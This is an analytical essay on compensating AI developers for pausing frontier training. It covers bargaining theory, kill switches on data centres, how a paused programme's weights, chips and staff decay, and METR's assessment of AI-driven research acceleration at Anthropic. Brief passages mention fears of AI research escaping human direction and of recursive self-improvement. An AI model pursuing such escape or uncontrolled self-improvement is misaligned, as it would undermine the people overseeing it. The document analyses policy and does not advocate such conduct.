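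Harstad also shows that an owner who personally values the forest earns less, because the buyer has less reason to fear that the owner will cut it down. Similarly, an AI chief executive who publicly urges the industry to slow down, as Amodei has, weakens the company's case for being paid to pause. A company that wanted the money would do better to appear reckless.

The comparison with forests is limited because a forest stands until somebody cuts it, whereas AI companies are already training new models. A government that wants a first pause therefore can't get it by waiting. The theory fits renewals better, because by then the company has stopped and the government might hope that it stays stopped without payment. Harstad mentions a case of this kind from the Solomon Islands, where villagers had agreed with the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group, to protect dolphins in return for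 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

Harstad's result also holds only if the buyer can avoid negotiating. If the two sides had to negotiate, they would agree at once. A pause law with compulsory arbitration might therefore remove much of the reward for staying ready, unless the arbitrator set a higher price for companies that could restart quickly.

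### Too ready to be trusted

Tristan Volpe's research on nuclear bargaining suggests that more readiness would not always raise the payment, which would limit how much readiness a developer wants. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) proposes that there is a "sweet spot" between too little nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, and too much. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) examines when states can use this capacity to win concessions from superpowers.

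A state with hardly any nuclear technology can't credibly threaten to build a bomb. A state that could build one very quickly can make the threat but has trouble credibly promising to hold back, and a superpower won't make concessions in return for a promise it doesn't believe. Bargaining works best between these extremes, and according to New Books Network's summary of Volpe's *Leveraging Latency*, the boundaries of that range line up with the capacity to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in the weapon's core. Volpe tests the argument on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

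In the model's terms, Δ would rise with readiness up to a point and then fall. A developer that holds a finished but unreleased AI model could release it within days of a dispute, so a government might doubt that any payment would restrain the developer for long. A developer that needed six months to restart would still be worth paying, and the government would have time to react if the deal broke down. A developer hoping for renewals might therefore choose to be less ready than it could be.

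It's unclear how well this argument applies to AI. A superpower can't order a foreign state to stop, but the US government has far more power over an American company, through courts and inspectors, so it can rely less on the company's promises. The argument seems more relevant to a deal between the United States and China. Even then, AI has no obvious equivalent of fissile material, a single scarce input that marks the boundary between a weak threat and one that is too strong.

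### What the model leaves out

D is a fixed number in the model, but it depends heavily on what competitors do. If rivals keep training while one company pauses, every month of rebuilding puts that company further behind, so readiness becomes more valuable. If everyone pauses under the same deal, nobody pulls ahead during the pause, but they all restart together. A company that then needs another six months to rebuild could lose customers permanently, so it isn't obvious that a wider pause makes companies less eager to stay ready.

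Some developers might not count delay as a loss. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By one country's estimate, the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that believed these figures might well rush if its rival did, but if the rival held back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A developer that saw its position this way would put a low, perhaps even negative, value on restarting quickly while its rivals had also stopped.

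Reputation could strengthen or weaken the incentive to stay ready, because a large team standing by may reassure a company's investors but make the public doubt that it means to pause. Researchers who joined to build new models may also leave, however generous the upkeep budget is. This would raise m because the company would have to pay more to keep the same people.

The model's largest omission is probably partial decay. It allows only full readiness or none, whereas the drillship owners could choose between warm and cold. Suppose a smaller core team costs $80 million a month and would avoid $6 billion of the $10 billion loss. With an expected pause of 60 months, full readiness is worth paying for only up to $167 million a month, so the company wouldn't spend the $200 million it costs. But it would pay for the core team, which is worth up to $100 million a month. The company would therefore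 keep much of its capability, where the simple model predicts it would keep none. Model weights cost so little to store that almost any chance of a restart justifies keeping them.

### Paying for inactivity, readiness or dismantlement

Any payment that grows with the company's capacity to restart is partly a payment for readiness. A contract might set compensation by how many chips the company has installed or how many researchers it employs, in order to reflect what the company is giving up. Those terms also give the company a reason to build and hire before the contract starts and to cut nothing while it runs. Credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, similarly gave some chemical factories a reason to produce more of it. A payer who wants to buy only inactivity should fix the amount in advance and, if possible, agree on the renewal terms at the same time.

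A payer who wants the company to stay ready can spend less by subsidising upkeep than by offering renewal premiums. In the 120-month case, a monthly grant of $120 million would leave the company paying $80 million towards upkeep, just below the $83 million threshold, so it would stay ready. The grant would cost $14.4 billion over the expected ten years, while a $2 billion premium on each of ten renewals would cost an extra $20 billion. The grant also carries less risk of rewarding threats, because the payer specifies which staff and equipment it wants the company to keep.

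Paying for an AI programme to be dismantled resembles buying a forest outright. Harstad (2016), in *The market for conservation and other hostages*, finds that renting a forest works better than buying it only when cutting is very profitable and the buyer would face a high cost of protecting the forest. The 2013 version explains why buyers tend to purchase conservation at home and rent it abroad, where guarding a forest is harder. By analogy, a government might pay to dismantle an AI programme on its own territory, where it can check that nobody rebuilds it, but make repeated payments to keep a foreign one paused. If so, deals between rival states would leave the most capability in place.

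In the 12-month case, the minimum price of dismantlement is $7.6 billion, which is the $10 billion loss minus the $2.4 billion of upkeep that the company no longer has to pay. This could be too low, because a company that had to delete its weights would lose more than a neglectful company that let its team disperse but kept the weights.

The timing of the payment is also a problem. Once the company has destroyed its equipment, it can no longer use it as a threat, and the payer has little reason to pay later instalments. The company would therefore want the money before destroying anything, but the payer would want proof of destruction first. An independent party could hold the money until inspectors confirmed the destruction.

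The company could also spend the compensation on a restart. If rebuilding costs $2 billion, a company that has received $7.6 billion can afford it. A contract for dismantlement would therefore also have to forbid rebuilding for some period, and somebody would have to enforce the ban.

### Whether keeping the capability is a fault

Some advocates of slowing AI development would want a paused developer to stay ready to restart. In Carlsmith's example, a country whose rival breaks the agreement faces a 60% risk of extinction if it lets the rival finish first and a 50% risk if it finishes first itself. A country that has dismantled its programme can't choose the lower risk. The ability to restart may also discourage the rival from cheating, because a short head start is worth less when the other side can respond within weeks. AI Futures Project's case for a domestic slowdown also depends on the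 ability to restart.

Safety research is another reason to preserve capability during a pause. Carlsmith argues that the most extreme forms of restraint, which shut down nearly all AI development, can fail to leave room for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. A pause is meant largely to give researchers time for that work. They need capable models to study, chips to run them on and engineers who understand them, and a developer that keeps all of these will also be ready to resume training.

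On the other hand, retaining capability means developers can build dangerous systems sooner after a pause ends. If a new chief executive or government took over, or a treaty collapsed, an intact team could be back at work within weeks, possibly before anyone had solved the safety problems that led to the pause.

Visible readiness can also make a pause more likely to break down. Carlsmith compares AI development to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. He warns that expecting others to defect can be self-fulfilling in such a game. A country that sees its rival keeping thousands of engineers on standby may conclude that the rival is about to restart development, and restart first.

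The weight these arguments deserve depends on who else has paused. If a single country pauses while others carry on, dismantling its programme mostly removes its ability to respond, so the case for keeping it is strong. If all the leading developers have paused and inspectors can verify it, there are fewer defectors to guard against, and retained capability mainly determines how fast the race would go if the deal failed.

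### Capability that disappears if the deal fails

AI Futures Project's Plan A is designed to preserve capability for an orderly restart but remove some of it if an agreement between the United States and China breaks down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the idea in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would agree to prohibit very rapid progress driven by AI systems that automate AI research. Slower progress would continue, with superintelligence arriving around 2040, and both countries would keep building data centres.

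Kokotajlo worries that the extra chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous than having no deal. If the two countries stopped on the brink of automated AI research and resumed some years later, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have used before. He proposes ensuring that data centres built after the deal can be destroyed if it breaks down. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. The two countries could also build the new centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a world war.

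This weakens the incentive to stay ready but doesn't remove it. Suppose the pause in the 12-month case is equally likely to end by agreement or in a breakdown, and that a breakdown eliminates the whole benefit of staying ready. Upkeep would pay off only half the time, and the threshold would fall from $833 million to $417 million a month. The company would still maintain its pipeline, because the threshold would remain well above $200 million.

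Plan A would not return the world to where it started, because kill switches don't affect knowledge. The plan requires developers to publish their training methods, so both countries would resume the race with their old chips and several years of better methods. It also depends on each government accepting that a rival can destroy some of its most valuable infrastructure. Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen.

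A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would remove capability at the start of a pause. It argues that existing frontier models already speed up the development of their successors, so a pause that kept them would leave developers too close to dangerous systems. Its author's "gut instinct" is that developers should delete the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The aim is to keep everyone at least two to three years away from AI that could fully automate its own improvement or help carry out a biological attack.

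Deleting private models can set developers back only as far as the best models with public weights, because anyone can download those. The proposal estimates that these are 6 to 8 months behind the leading private models, so at the normal pace of development, deletion would set developers back by less than a year. The delay would be longer if the pause also restricted chips. The proposal treats the two measures as partial substitutes. It suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a given limit on chips might be about as risky as allowing an older model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips.

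For a government paying compensation, limiting chips looks like a better purchase than deleting models. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model. Deletion would also take away models that companies are selling and safety researchers are studying, and a company that lost its main product would expect far more compensation than one that had to serve it on fewer chips.

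The authority overseeing the pause could also order further deletions under the proposal. If a much more efficient training method leaked, for example, developers might have to destroy their best permitted model and fall back on an earlier one. A company that expected such an order would have a strong reason to hide a copy of its weights beforehand, especially if the order came without compensation.

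## Which parts of a paused programme last and which decay

The parts of a company's pipeline decay at very different speeds, and the restart time depends on whichever part takes longest to restore. A hidden copy of a model's weights would work just as well after ten years, but the team that trained the model would probably have scattered by then. The calculations in the previous section mostly left out these differences and treated the pipeline as either ready or lapsed.

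A paused programme can lose assets, as when a chip fails or an engineer leaves, or its assets can keep working but fall behind those of competitors. Only losses lengthen the restart time, because restarting means returning to the programme's old pace, not catching up with competitors. Falling behind makes the restart less valuable to the company.

### Weights, data and code

Weights cost almost nothing to store. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint, which lets engineers resume an unfinished training run, also includes the optimizer's running values and might take up 14 terabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of about $20 per terabyte a month, the company would pay $40 a month for the weights and $280 for the checkpoint. Protecting them from theft costs far more. If the company deleted every copy, it would have to repeat months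 of pretraining and then the post-training.

But the commercial value of weights can fall quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, describes a scenario in which the government forces a company to hand over a model. Within a quarter, the model is no longer at the frontier, and within a year it risks falling behind what capable hobbyists can run themselves. This assumes that other companies keep developing new models. If everyone paused, an old model could remain competitive for as long as the pause lasted.

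Text collected for pretraining also remains useful, though it contains nothing about events after it was collected. Training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises during reinforcement learning, need more maintenance. They are software, so they can break when the tools they rely on change, and a task that challenged last year's model may be too easy for the next one.

Customers provide another kind of data. According to jhallard, companies use customers' preferences, corrections and unusual requests in post-training, which improves the product and attracts more users. A paused company that keeps selling can keep collecting this data, unless the pause includes AI Futures Project's proposed ban on training on it. A company that withdraws its product stops receiving the data and can't easily buy a substitute.

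The company can copy its code as easily as its weights, but the code depends on outside software and on particular chips. A few engineers could keep it working by training a small model with it every week or so, if the contract allowed that. After five years of neglect, the company might have to rewrite large parts of it for new hardware.

Good records help, but they can't replace a working programme. Until 1989, the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores, or pits, of American nuclear weapons, up to 2,000 a year. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article reposted by Cold War Patriots, the plant documented everything it did, but after it closed, the records went into boxes in a vault and were nearly forgotten. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015), the United States made only 29 pits for its stockpile in the quarter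 of a century after 1989. The country needed few new pits once the Cold War ended, so the low number doesn't prove that it had forgotten how to make them. Still, when Congress demanded 80 pits a year by 2027, it was unclear how the government could make that many.

### Chips, power and contracts

Chips wear out fairly slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. That rate is equivalent to about nine such faults a year for every 100 chips. Many chips presumably returned to work after a reset or repair, so the share that failed permanently was probably lower. Idle chips should last longer still, because they avoid most of the heat and strain.

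Companies disagree about how long their servers will remain useful. In 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened that of its own to five and a half. For $11 billion of servers, the annual depreciation charge is $2.2 billion over five years or $2 billion over five and a half. Neither charge belongs in the cost of staying ready, because the company has already bought the servers. These accounting lives also aren't hard limits on how long the hardware can be used. In 2025, cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020.

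The company can avoid spending on electricity and repairs. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At $70 a megawatt-hour, the electricity to run them at full load for a year would cost about $86 million. The company could switch the chips off and save most of that, or run them for customers whose payments cover it.

A company that keeps its chips during a pause can restart much sooner than one that has to replace them. jhallard estimates that repurposing existing computing capacity takes weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. A company that gave up its grid connection might also wait years for another. Long contracts like those reported at Anthropic make such a loss less likely.

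### How quickly staff leave

A company can't keep all its researchers through a pause, since some would leave even without one. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm, found that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These rates are above the technology industry average, which is around 40% to 50% according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*.

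If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic's figure would imply that 89% of a team remained after one year and 57% after five, and OpenAI's would imply 82% and 37%. Either company would still have at least 95% of the team after three months. A pause could easily change how fast people leave, by reducing the value of their shares or by leaving them no better job to move to.

The overall retention rate is also a poor guide to whether the people who matter most will stay. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that by 2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's 2023 paper introducing Llama still worked at the company. In June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, and John Jumper, of its protein-structure system AlphaFold. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that both announced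 their departures in the same week.

Companies normally cover such losses by hiring. According to figures Fortune (2026) obtained from Zeki, which tracks technical talent, DeepMind hired about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left in 2025. SignalFire, as relayed by OODA Loop, put the ratio for Anthropic's engineers at only 2.68. Zeki and SignalFire may count different jobs, but the gap is so large that the exact ratios are hard to trust. In both sets of figures, though, every company hired more people than it lost.

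New employees normally learn from colleagues who are training a frontier model. A paused company could still hire, but it couldn't teach people on a live training run. If only one company paused, its staff could keep practising by moving to a competitor. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Fortune's report, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

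A company loses more when its staff leave if much of what they know isn't in its records. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and perhaps nobody could. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, which could be lost if designers retired without training successors.

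A co-written chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former employees of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but one said the programs captured 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosive yield came within 25% of it. They relied on what they called judgment to decide which parts of a simulation to trust. One had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook and couldn't. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

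Nuclear weapons designers learned from tests when their judgment was wrong. Similarly, AI researchers use small experiments to predict how a large model will turn out, then train the model to check. If a pause allows small experiments but bans large runs, researchers can keep making these predictions but can't find out whether they are right. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that nuclear design skills might vanish after a break of about two generations. Proposed AI pauses are far shorter, so the more realistic danger is that skills weaken and teams break up.

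### What went wrong with Fogbank

The US government lost, and had to recover, some knowledge of this kind about Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 submarine-launched nuclear warhead. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more when it decided to refurbish the warheads. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that almost all the experts had retired or left by then. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, had few records of how to make the material, and only a small pilot plant survived.

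The NNSA decided in 2000 to build a new factory, which opened about a year late. In March 2007, the agency found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was then delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop an alternative material. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the plant that would assemble the warheads, on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

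The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays a later explanation from Los Alamos that the new process had produced a purer material than the old one, and the warhead needed the impurity. This apparently wasn't in the old records, presumably because the original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

Lost knowledge wasn't the only cause of the delay. According to a commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the auditors' report suggests that poor planning and incompetent management mattered at least as much. GAO noted that the factory's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly, and that the NNSA had run short of money for experiments at the pilot plant. The NNSA eventually recovered, and in answers published by the Center it claimed that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

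The National Nuclear Security Administration took about eight years to get from the decision to a certified process, partly because it had lost its records, experts and factory. A paused AI company that keeps all three should take much less time.

### How much AI companies depend on particular people

Training code is a more complete record than a factory's written instructions, because running it on the same data repeats the whole process, including quirks that nobody had noticed. The Fogbank problem could return when engineers rewrite the code for new chips or clean the data differently, since they might remove something that had been helping. A company could avoid this by keeping its old chips and changing nothing, but its engineers would only be repeating old work.

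Much of the routine work of a training run is also already automatic. In the 54 days Meta described, the Llama 3 run stopped 466 times, including for planned maintenance, but needed significant manual intervention only three times. Large parts of the engineering may also be automated. jhallard says that daily work at these companies is overwhelmingly software development and that all of them are trying to automate as much research and development as they can. A company allowed to use its best model internally during a pause would therefore still have help with part of its missing engineers' work, but it would lose that help if the pause required it to delete the model.

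On the other hand, jhallard says that companies have no settled recipe for producing a frontier model. Staff choose some of the settings for a run on little more than instinct. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and a run that looked ordinary may disappoint and need careful work to diagnose. jhallard argues that a handful of researchers can determine whether a company leads the field or is in the middle of it, and cites Meta as evidence. Meta offered researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but had still not caught up with the leading American companies by early 2026. Meta could have fallen behind for other reasons, and this is one former insider's view.

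Researchers still supply AI models with ideas and tell them what to pursue next, according to 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese essay that draws on interviews in New York magazine. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable at Anthropic, left in September 2026 partly because he feared that AI research might escape human direction. If he is right about the next generation of models, Anthropic could come to depend less on particular researchers during a pause of only a year or two, provided the pause lets it go on improving its models.

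A company could probably repeat an old training run with the original code and logs and part of the original team. Designing a better model seems to require more of the original people, or others with similar experience. Losing those people would therefore lengthen the restart time even if the old code worked immediately.

New companies offer a rough guide to how long it takes to build a team. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and by early 2026 jhallard counted it, with a "maybe", among the companies at the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab started in February 2025 with about 20 former OpenAI employees. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that it raised $2 billion, released a tool for fine-tuning models that October and had lost three senior people by the following January. An experienced team can form within months, but reaching the frontier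 takes longer, and the team may not stay together. Both companies could recruit people with recent experience of large models, which nobody would have after a long pause by the whole industry.

### Why a change of job may preserve the skills

A paused company could keep its researchers working by moving them to customer service systems or safety research, as Anthropic did with some staff in 2026, and they would go on using most of the same skills.

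Engineers who serve a model to millions of customers keep thousands of chips working together, find faulty hardware and make the model run efficiently, much as they would during a training run. Safety researchers fine-tune models, build tests and investigate strange behaviour, which is good practice for working out why a training run has gone wrong. If they train small models for experiments, they also practise pretraining.

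During a pause, staff would get little practice managing a single training run that lasts for months on tens of thousands of chips, and such runs have some problems that never arise in small experiments. Relatively few people need that skill, so a company could preserve much of its ability to restart by keeping a small core team together.

Nuclear weapons programmes have also drawn on skills from related fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that relevant tacit knowledge can come from civilian nuclear power and other military technologies, which weakens their case that stopping weapons design would make the knowledge disappear. After the Cold War, Western governments relied on a similar overlap when they gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research.

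Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that irreversible disarmament means unravelling a weapons programme's skills and institutions as well as its materials. A payer who wanted to slow an AI company's restart in this way would have to stop its customer work and safety research too. The payer would then have to replace the company's revenue and give up the research that the pause was supposed to make time for.

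Staff who stay may work more slowly. In the dispute with the government that jhallard imagines, employees stop working late and communicate more formally before anyone resigns, and a routine project takes twice as long. A pause that staff resent could have the same effect, and an outsider would struggle to detect it from a staff list.

### Which asset sets the restart time

The table ranks the assets from most to least persistent. The times are rough estimates of how long it would take to restore each asset to its former working order, and nobody has measured them at a paused AI company. The assumed pause is one in which the whole industry stops frontier training but keeps selling existing models. The company replaces broken chips and moves its training staff to customer and safety work, but doesn't replace those who leave. It can restore the assets at the same time, so restarting takes as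 long as restoring the slowest one.

To restart after a three-month pause, the company mainly has to take chips back from paying customers. After a year, rebuilding the training team takes longer than recovering the chips. Different terms could change this order. A company that dismissed its researchers at the start would be short of staff even after three months, and one that gave up its chips and power contracts might wait longer for hardware than for people.

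| Asset, from most to least persistent | What keeps it usable | After 3 months (estimate) | After 1 year (estimate) | After 5 years (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Secure copies; storage costs very little | Days | Days | 1–2 weeks |
| Code and experiment records | A few engineers and regular small training runs | Days | 1–3 weeks | 2–4 months |
| Datasets and training environments | Storage, repairs and new customer data | Days | 2–6 weeks | 3–6 months |
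| Chips, power and supplier contracts | Repairs, replacements and paying customers | **2–4 weeks: sets the restart time** | 3–6 weeks | 3–9 months |
| Staff and their unwritten knowledge | Pay and closely related work | 1–2 weeks | **1–3 months: sets the restart time** | **9–18 months: sets the restart time** |

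## How capability can keep growing during a pause

While a paused company slowly loses staff, other parts of its pipeline can improve. Builders can finish its new data centres, and the researchers who stay can find better methods with help from its existing models. These gains determine how strong a model the company can build after it restarts.

### Where the progress comes from

The most visible source of growth is construction. Companies order chips and arrange power long before they need them, so most of the building under way when a pause begins will probably continue. The company can use the new data centres to train a larger model after the pause, even though they don't improve any model during it.

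Algorithmic researchers look for changes to a model's design, data or training procedure that achieve the same performance with less compute. They usually try an idea on small models first, so a ban on large training runs still allows much of this work.

Developers can also keep post-training the models they have. The gains probably shrink as a model approaches the limits set by its pretraining, but outsiders don't know where those limits are.

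Better tools can make a model more useful without changing its weights. Engineers might give it access to a company's files, or write software that lets many copies divide up a task. Cheaper inference has a similar effect, because the model can work on a problem for longer at the same price.

Finally, AI systems can do some of the research. They write code for experiments, run the experiments and analyse the results, which speeds up work on algorithms, post-training and tools.

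The table compares four possible scopes, and assumes that each forbids only what its heading describes.

| Source of progress | Ban on release | Ban on large pretraining runs | Ban on all training | Ban on all AI research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Small-scale algorithmic research | Continues | Continues | Theory only, since nobody can train a model to test an idea | Stops |
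| Post-training of existing models | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Tools and cheaper inference | Continues | Continues | Continues | Mostly stops, though customer service needs some engineering |
| AI systems doing research | Continues | Continues | Continues, without training experiments | Stops |

Even a ban on all research and development lets construction continue. To stop that, a contract has to limit chips or data centres separately.

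### Measuring momentum

Effective compute combines the two main inputs by multiplying the amount of hardware by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company with twice the chips and methods that need half as much computation has four times the effective compute. Momentum can then be expressed as a share of normal growth:

momentum share = ln(growth in effective compute during the pause) ÷ ln(growth expected without the pause)

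The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling count equally, wherever it starts.

Suppose that in a normal year a company's compute grows 5x and its algorithms improve 3x, so its effective compute grows 15x. During a one-year pause, its compute still grows 5x, but algorithmic progress runs at half its logarithmic rate, so the algorithms improve by √3, or about 1.7x. Effective compute then grows 5 × √3, or about 8.7x. Since ln(8.7) is about 80% of ln(15), the company still gets about 80% of a normal year's logarithmic growth, equivalent to 9.6 months at the normal rate.

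If building stops too, only the 1.7x accrues. That is 20% of normal momentum, or 2.4 months.

These figures describe what the company could use, though it may not have used any of it yet. Improvements it makes to its models during the pause are momentum in the strict sense, while chips left unused until the restart are overhang. The rough calculation of the delay a payer buys should therefore split the 9.6 months between momentum and overhang.

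The example also assumes that equal multiplications of effective compute bring equal progress, and that the company can put all its new chips into training. The half rate for algorithms is only an assumption too. The 5x is high for construction alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, but part of that growth came from longer runs and from using more of the available chips for a single run.

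### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to algorithms becoming 2.8x more efficient each year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. The study covered pretraining but not the later reinforcement learning methods, so the current rate could be higher. The last row of the table therefore uses an illustrative rate of 10x a year. It still assumes that compute grows 5x a year and that algorithmic progress continues at half its logarithmic rate during the pause.

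| Yearly algorithmic improvement | Growth without a pause | Momentum if building continues | Momentum if building stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x (slow end of Epoch's interval) | 9x | 87% | 13% |
| 2.8x (Epoch's central estimate) | 14x | 80% | 20% |
| 5.3x (fast end of Epoch's interval) | 26x | 75% | 25% |
| 10x (illustration) | 50x | 71% | 29% |

Faster algorithmic progress makes a construction freeze less effective, but the results vary far less than the estimates of that progress. In every row, whether building continues affects the result much more than which estimate is right.

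A single yearly rate may be misleading, though, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from the estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of important innovations on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other innovations in the literature added a further gain of less than tenfold.

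Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. Once Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this, they could explain a gain of 6,930x. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the headline rate, and a company confined to small models would benefit less from new methods until the pause ended.

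### Whether research needs large experiments

An improvement that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained it on one machine with eight chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips at a time.

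So even a very strict cap on experiments would probably not have halted research. But half of the innovations needed more resources than such a cap would have allowed, and counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. Barnett also found that among innovations needing substantial resources, the requirement doubled each year, so a fixed cap might stop more new ideas each year.

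How much a cap slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by AI systems. If a company keeps all its researchers but only a fifth of its research compute, the formula gives a pace of 0.2^0.45, or 48% of normal. The half rate in the example therefore corresponds to a pause that leaves a company about a fifth of its research compute. AI Futures Project's looser rule would leave about that much to a company that had used half its chips for research. A company that kept all its researchers but only 1% of its research compute would still progress at 13% of its normal pace.

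Greenblatt's formula may understate how much losing research compute would slow a company. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace research compute. In their baseline model, it could do so easily. In a second model, which accounted for how large frontier experiments had become, more of one was of little use without more of the other. That would make the slowdown larger than the formula implies, but four companies over ten years provide too little data to settle which model is right.

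### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI systems speed up research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, it spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which was not paused. METR saw data on the company's computing use and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The headline conclusions were not redacted, and thezvi quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on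 recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of it, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

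METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but allows that other causes played a large role in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

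Employees told METR that AI systems contribute more by assisting people than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought, and a programmer who finishes her code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to run.

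Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times as it learned more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

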